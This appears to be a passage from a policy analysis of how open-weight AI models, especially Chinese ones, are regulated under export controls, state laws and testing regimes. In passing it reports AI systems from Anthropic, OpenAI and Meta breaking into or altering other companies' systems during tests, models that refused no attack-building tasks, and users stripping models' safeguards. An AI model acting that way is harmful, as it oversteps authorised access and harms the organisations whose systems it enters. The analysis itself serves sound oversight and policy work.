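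China requires every generative AI service for the public to pass a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China before launch, and the agency can fine or suspend the provider. More than 700 large models had completed the filing by the end of 2025, according to Graylin and Rosenwasser, who cite this as proof that a country can review models in advance and still develop AI quickly. However, the 2023 rules cover services offered to the public in mainland China, not organisations that develop or use the technology without offering such a service. They also don't clearly cover posting weights for foreigners to download. The assessment largely covers political and other forbidden content, so a filing is poor evidence that a model will refuse to help a hacker. Z.ai offers its models to the Chinese public, but its GLM-5.3 refused none of the attack scenarios in Irregular's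 tests.

In the United States, safety duties come from the states. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. Its main duties apply only to those that also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. They must publish a safety framework and assess catastrophic risks before they release a model. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The law has no exemption for open weights, because it defines deployment to include letting others copy or modify a model. But GLM-5's main training run used only about a fifteenth of the 10^26 threshold, and California would struggle to collect a fine from its developer in Beijing.

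New York's RAISE Act will apply from 1 January 2027 to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) reports that Illinois' SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027 and will require independent audits from 2028. President Trump's order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so these laws stand unless Congress or a court overrides them.

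| Rule | Status in December 2026 | If someone runs the weights privately |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | In force | The user has no duty under these articles, unless it retrains the model heavily and supplies it to others |
| China's security assessment and filing | In force | No filing, if the user offers no service to the public |
| California SB 53 | In force | No duty for the user; the developer must still have published its framework |
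| New York RAISE Act, Illinois SB 315 | From January 2027 | No duty for the user |
| June 2026 executive order | Voluntary | No duty for anyone |

Incident reporting weakens most when people run their own copies of a model. The developer has no logs of what they do, so it will usually learn of an incident from the police or the press, if at all.

### Hosts, clouds and sharing platforms

A law on hosting companies could restore some of the control a developer gives up by publishing weights. The companies that serve open models to customers can filter requests and close accounts, and many are American. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, adds that people mostly get the weights from Hugging Face or run them on servers from companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, all of which are subject to US law.

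No federal law specifically requires hosts to apply filters or check customers for misuse. BIS's November 2026 chip rule makes some data centre operators identify their large customers, but it concerns Chinese companies' access to computing power, not what a model does. Officials considered an executive order that would have made American hosts of Chinese models guarantee their security and accept liability if someone compromised them, according to ChinaTechNews' *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), summarising an Axios report. The plan failed because other officials worried about the effect on innovation.

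The EU has gone a little further through liability law. Its revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must adopt by 9 December 2026, treats software, including AI systems, as a product whose maker is liable for defects. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A company that sells a product built on an open model may therefore be liable under the directive, although a volunteer who posted the same model would not be.

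Rules on hosts do little about someone who rents bare servers, because the cloud company normally doesn't see the requests sent to the model. Renting enough H200 chips to run a private copy of GLM-5.2 costs around $15 an hour. The cloud company could check its customers' identities, but a criminal may be using a stolen account. Smaller open models can run on an ordinary computer without a host.

### The June 2026 executive order

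President Trump's executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), is the federal government's main measure on testing advanced models. It told agencies to build a classified process for measuring how well models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

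Developers may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners. The order also created a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, to find software flaws, prioritize fixes and distribute patches, and asked agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get suitable tools.

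The section on testing says that it doesn't authorise any mandatory licence for releasing a model, but this limits only that section. Commerce could still use its separate powers under the EAR, as it did on 12 June, so the voluntary process didn't protect developers who relied on it from a licence requirement.

The administration finalised its voluntary AI safety tests in early August, days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their own systems had broken into other companies, according to *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026). Two days later, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported that the framework would leave out open-weight models. By 13 August, the White House was reportedly preparing to include powerful open-weight models after all, according to *White House AI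 Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (PYMNTS, 2026). CBS News reported that the White House still hadn't published the framework on 10 September.

MacCarthy thinks the exemption made no sense, and his best example is Meta. Its closed model Muse Spark 1.1 altered another company's systems during a test, and Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version. Under the exemption, that next version would have faced less review than Muse Spark 1.1, even though Meta could switch off the closed model and nobody could recall the published weights.

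### What Washington has done about Chinese models

By December 2026 the United States had threatened Chinese open-weight developers more often than it had acted against them. In June an interagency panel approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies to the Entity List, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026).

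US officials renewed the threats after Moonshot released Kimi K3. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused the company of distilling American models through a platform designed to avoid detection and of using export-controlled Nvidia servers in Thailand. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned that sanctions and Entity List designations were possible and that "open source is not open season on American IP" (Truth on the Market, *Open Models, Closed Minds*, 2026). In September, three security agencies publicly accused six Chinese companies of large-scale distillation (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, 2026). But *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) found no Entity List designation over distillation as of mid-October.

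In a later listing, on 24 November, the Commerce Department added Apex, Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary, and six companies linked to the data centre operator Megaspeed because officials thought they might divert AI chips, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026). Alibaba said it would fight the listing and that Apex had "never diverted" restricted chips (Stanciuc, 2026, *US blacklists Alibaba’s Singapore unit Apex over its Megaspeed ties*). Alibaba's Qwen models remained available after the listing.

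Adding a developer to the Entity List would affect its published models less than the threats imply. The list restricts what people may send to a listed company, not what they may take from it. Z.ai has been on the list since January 2025, and Americans still use its models, although ChinaTechNews writes that a listing would effectively block American access to Chinese laboratories' technology. A listing does make it harder for the developer to buy chips, and it may scare off cautious customers.

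Procurement bans are a more direct way to reduce use. On 8 June the Pentagon added Alibaba and Baidu to its list of Chinese military companies, which keeps them from getting defence contracts, though they can still do business in the United States, according to Tang (2026), in *Pentagon labels tech giant Alibaba and electric car maker BYD*. Zhou describes two bills that would go further:

- The China FIREWALL Act, introduced on 1 October, would bar federal agencies from using models from "foreign entities of concern", and from buying software built on them.
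- Section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill would bar the Pentagon from using models linked to ten Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. It would also cover derivative models, meaning those that someone fine-tuned, merged, compressed or distilled from them.

Neither was law when Zhou wrote. The rule on derivatives resembles ITAR's see-through rule, because the restriction follows the Chinese component into an American product. It would be hard to apply. An auditor with the right files can sometimes prove a merge, as Nex's developers did with Rio's model. But a distilled model contains none of the original weights, so even an honest contractor might not know that a supplier had trained on a Chinese model's answers.

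American companies have also acted on their own. In October Anthropic introduced defences against distillation, including a function that stops users from editing the conversation history and a system that detects bulk extraction. Anthropic reports that these defences reduced the reasoning text outsiders could extract by 90 to 99 percent. David Sacks suggested that such defences make government action less urgent.

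### Why a ban on published files is hard to enforce

Export law is unsuited to banning Chinese weights because it restricts what leaves American control, not what Americans bring in. ChinaTechNews reports that Commerce officials once drafted rules under a separate power over technology supply chains, but the rules were never adopted.

Controls on open weights are difficult in practice because copies already exist. GLM-5.2's compressed weights take up about 750 gigabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard drive. The AI reporter Tony Peng, quoted by MacCarthy, argues that a ban would stop legitimate American companies from using such models while criminals abroad kept downloading them. MacCarthy replies that governments ban guns although criminals still get them, and that driving dangerous models onto the dark web would make them unattractive to most users.

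His reply is convincing about ordinary companies, which would probably comply, but much weaker about determined attackers. Unlike guns, weights can be copied for free, and an attacker needs to find only one copy. A ban on hosting would also remove the copies that someone can still monitor. If 100 people use a Chinese model through American hosts and 10 of them switch to private copies after the ban, those 10 no longer face any filter. This does harm only if some of the 10 are dangerous, but dangerous users have the most reason to switch.

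### Control before publication, and through chips

Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models, but "only at the right chokepoints". Two possible chokepoints are the period before a developer publishes the weights and the supply of computing power.

BIS can require a licence for unpublished weights, but a developer avoids that requirement by publishing them, so to control open weights BIS would have to restrict publication itself. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but recommends that any licensing system include First Amendment protections. The Supreme Court set out such protections for films in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), which required a censor to decide quickly and go to court to stop a film, and required the court to rule promptly. A BIS licensing system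 would probably fail that test if the agency could leave an application unanswered for months. A US restriction on publication would also leave Chinese developers free to publish.

The main constraint on Chinese developers is their supply of chips. Chip controls can delay their next open model, but can't recall models they have already released or make any of them safer. According to Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), the controls limit Chinese companies' computing power, but laboratories such as DeepSeek have adapted by making their models more efficient. Moonshot's temporary pause on new subscriptions to Kimi K3 suggests that the chip shortage affects how many people a developer can serve as well as what it can train. Once the weights are public, though, companies with more chips can serve the model instead.

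### A narrower target

The June order covered every use of two models by every foreigner. Commerce could instead have restricted particular uses. Rozenshtein argues in Lawfare that some outputs, such as working attack tools, are controlled technology. That argument would support a control on those outputs without restricting the Canadian lawyer. The 2014 satellite reform is the best precedent, because it kept only the most sensitive technologies under ITAR and gave most builders of ordinary satellites less reason to avoid American parts.

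A narrow control is also easier to design around. After the October 2022 chip rules, Nvidia sold Chinese customers the A800, a version of its A100 chip with slower links to other chips, which put it just outside the limits. BIS brought the A800 under the rules a year later by changing how it measured performance. For models, it is hard even to decide where the limit should be. GLM-5.2 refused none of the attack-building tasks that didn't mention a malicious motive, and a defender may make exactly the same requests. A control on dangerous outputs therefore works only as well as the developer's filters, which the two sides disagreed about in June.

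An article in Just Security favours assessing models case by case over blanket export controls on open models. Such controls would require identity checks, which would end open access, and would do little about misuse within the United States.

### Licences for trusted partners

If the same request can come from a defender or an attacker, the government can judge the user rather than the request. Lutnick did this on 26 June, when he let more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos 5 again, and the executive order provides for a similar list. This keeps the model available to people who need it for defence, so they have less reason to look for a substitute.

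The main objection to a trusted-partner system is that officials and large developers choose who counts as trusted. Even a company as well known as Hugging Face had to fall back on GLM-5.2 during an intrusion. Foreign partners have more reason to worry, because an ally trusted in April could be shut out in June. South Korean institutions had used an earlier version of Mythos, but the June list covered American organisations. Satellite makers complained more about delays than refusals, and a trusted-partner system could also lose customers through delays, even if it approved almost everyone.

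Mayer Brown warns that the legal claim behind the June letter could extend to any company that offers AI through the cloud. Clear approval criteria would therefore help companies that don't yet have a restricted model.

### A foreign availability test

Foreign availability means that buyers can get a comparable product from a source outside US control. Part 768 of the EAR sets out a formal test for items that BIS controls for national security reasons. The product must be of comparable quality and actually available from a non-US source in large enough quantities to make the US control ineffective. The Export Control Reform Act also states that unilateral controls are generally less effective for items that are widely available abroad.

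The last three conditions are easy for open weights to meet, since copying a file costs almost nothing. Comparable quality is harder to establish because it depends on the task. A test based on the task in Amazon's report, which Kimi K2.7 could also do, would have counted against the June order. One based on the hardest attacks, where Kimi K3 was far behind the best closed models, would have supported a control. This is a good reason to combine the test with a narrow scope.

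*Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (Cody, 2026) argues that the reversal of the June order showed how hard it was to sustain while comparable capabilities were available elsewhere. But Commerce lifted the order after Anthropic had built a new classifier and made its promises, which could also explain the reversal. It is unclear whether Part 768 applied, because Lutnick relied on a different kind of control.

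The 2025 rule on model weights applied the test almost automatically, by exempting closed models weaker than the best open one. The satellite reform also took foreign sources into account. Such a test stops the government from imposing costs for no benefit. However, it can be out of date within months, and Beijing could defeat an American control by paying a developer to publish a strong model. It also doesn't allow for temporary controls, though a product that will have a foreign equivalent in six months may still be worth controlling until then.

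### Common rules with allies, and with China

A buyer can't escape a control by changing suppliers if every supplier's government has the same control. Lithography is the best example, because Japan and the Netherlands restricted it along with the United States, and China still has no competitive replacement for EUV. With satellites, customers could avoid US controls by buying from European builders.

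For AI models, the nearest substitutes come from China. An agreement among the US, France and South Korea could cover Mistral and the Korean developers, but not GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3. MacCarthy therefore proposes cooperating with China on cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control, and suggested starting at the US-China AI safety talks planned for September 2026.

Beijing may be open to some of this. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that Xi Jinping's July speech encouraged open source but also called for security and controllability, and concludes that the government hasn't decided how to balance them. Beijing is the only government that can easily stop a Chinese developer before it publishes a model's weights. But Chinese companies gain customers and influence by giving weights away, and Washington would have trouble telling whether Beijing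 was holding back its strongest models for safety or to keep them for itself.

### Selling American models, including open ones

Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* argues that export controls can buy time but can't determine who leads in AI, so the United States should make models that others want to build on. It cites Hugging Face, where Chinese models accounted for 41 percent of downloads over the past year and developers have made more than 200,000 derivatives of Qwen. The State Department is pursuing foreign customers through Pax Silica, its programme for an American-led AI supply chain, and 35 countries signed its declaration on AI in the summer of 2026, according to Axios.

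American companies are also publishing more capable open models. Zhou reported that in early October Reflection AI, a start-up in which Nvidia has invested about $800 million, released Beam, a 501-billion-parameter model for coding and agent work.

The satellite and chip cases both partly support making American products easier to buy. Thales Alenia Space still buys American components. But Beijing held back H200 chips that Washington had licensed, so an offer isn't enough if the buyer's government wants something else. Unpredictable controls also work against promoting exports. Daniel Remler, a former State Department adviser, told Axios that after the June order the whole industry was "kind of frozen in place".

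An American open model such as Beam has the same main safety weakness as a Chinese one, because nobody can monitor or withdraw private copies. Its one advantage is that American law can reach its developer before publication. Replacing Qwen with Beam would therefore improve safety only if that law required useful precautions.

### Testing rules for every model

MacCarthy would require safety reviews for all models sold in the United States, open or closed, foreign or domestic. The June order shows why nationality is a poor basis for a safety measure. Its terms did not restrict American criminals, for whom the technique in Amazon's report would have worked equally well.

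A testing rule also gives developers little reason to avoid American content, because it depends on where they sell a model, not on how they made it. To avoid the rule, they would have to give up the American market. The EU already regulates on this basis, and the licence for Hunyuan shows that a few developers will accept losing a market.

Users of open models can remove the safeguards that a developer had to build, sometimes within minutes. MacCarthy answers that people can also strip safeguards from closed models by fine-tuning or distillation. That understates the difference, since a closed developer controls fine-tuning on its own service and can stop offering it. A better answer is that reviewers can test a model after removing its refusals, and regulators could use the results to decide whether the developer may publish it. Regulators would then have to enforce any ban on publication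 against foreign developers, with the difficulties described above. They might also protect the companies they regulate from competition. Sacks has accused the leading closed developers of wanting the government "to eliminate their open-source competition".

### What a few months' delay is worth

A control can be worthwhile even if everyone expects substitutes to catch up. AISI found that open models were four to seven months behind closed ones on cyber tasks. If defenders use that time to repair software, attackers will have fewer targets when they get similar abilities.

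Suppose widely used software contains 10,000 serious flaws that a new model can find, and that defenders with early access fix 15 percent of the remaining flaws each month. If attackers get an equally capable model after one month, 8,500 flaws are left. If they get it after six months, the number is:

10,000 × 0.85^6 ≈ 3,770

Defenders fix about 4,700 flaws in the five extra months. If they fixed only 2 percent a month, they would fix about 940. The delay helps far more when someone organises the repairs, as the Treasury's clearinghouse is meant to do.

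The argument also depends on who has the model during the delay. The June order initially cut Project Glasswing's partners off from Mythos 5 for two weeks, even though they were using such models to find flaws. The executive order's design is better because it gives the government and trusted partners access first. A control should also be credited only with the delay it adds, and Anthropic had already kept Mythos from the public since April without any order.

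Repeated controls could also encourage developers elsewhere to catch up sooner, which would shorten the delay from later controls. In chips, YMTC has responded to controls with a campaign to replace American tools. The risk may be worth taking once for a very dangerous ability, but much less so every few months.

Anthropic reports that Glasswing's partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. The number they fixed before open models caught up would be a better measure of the delay's benefit.
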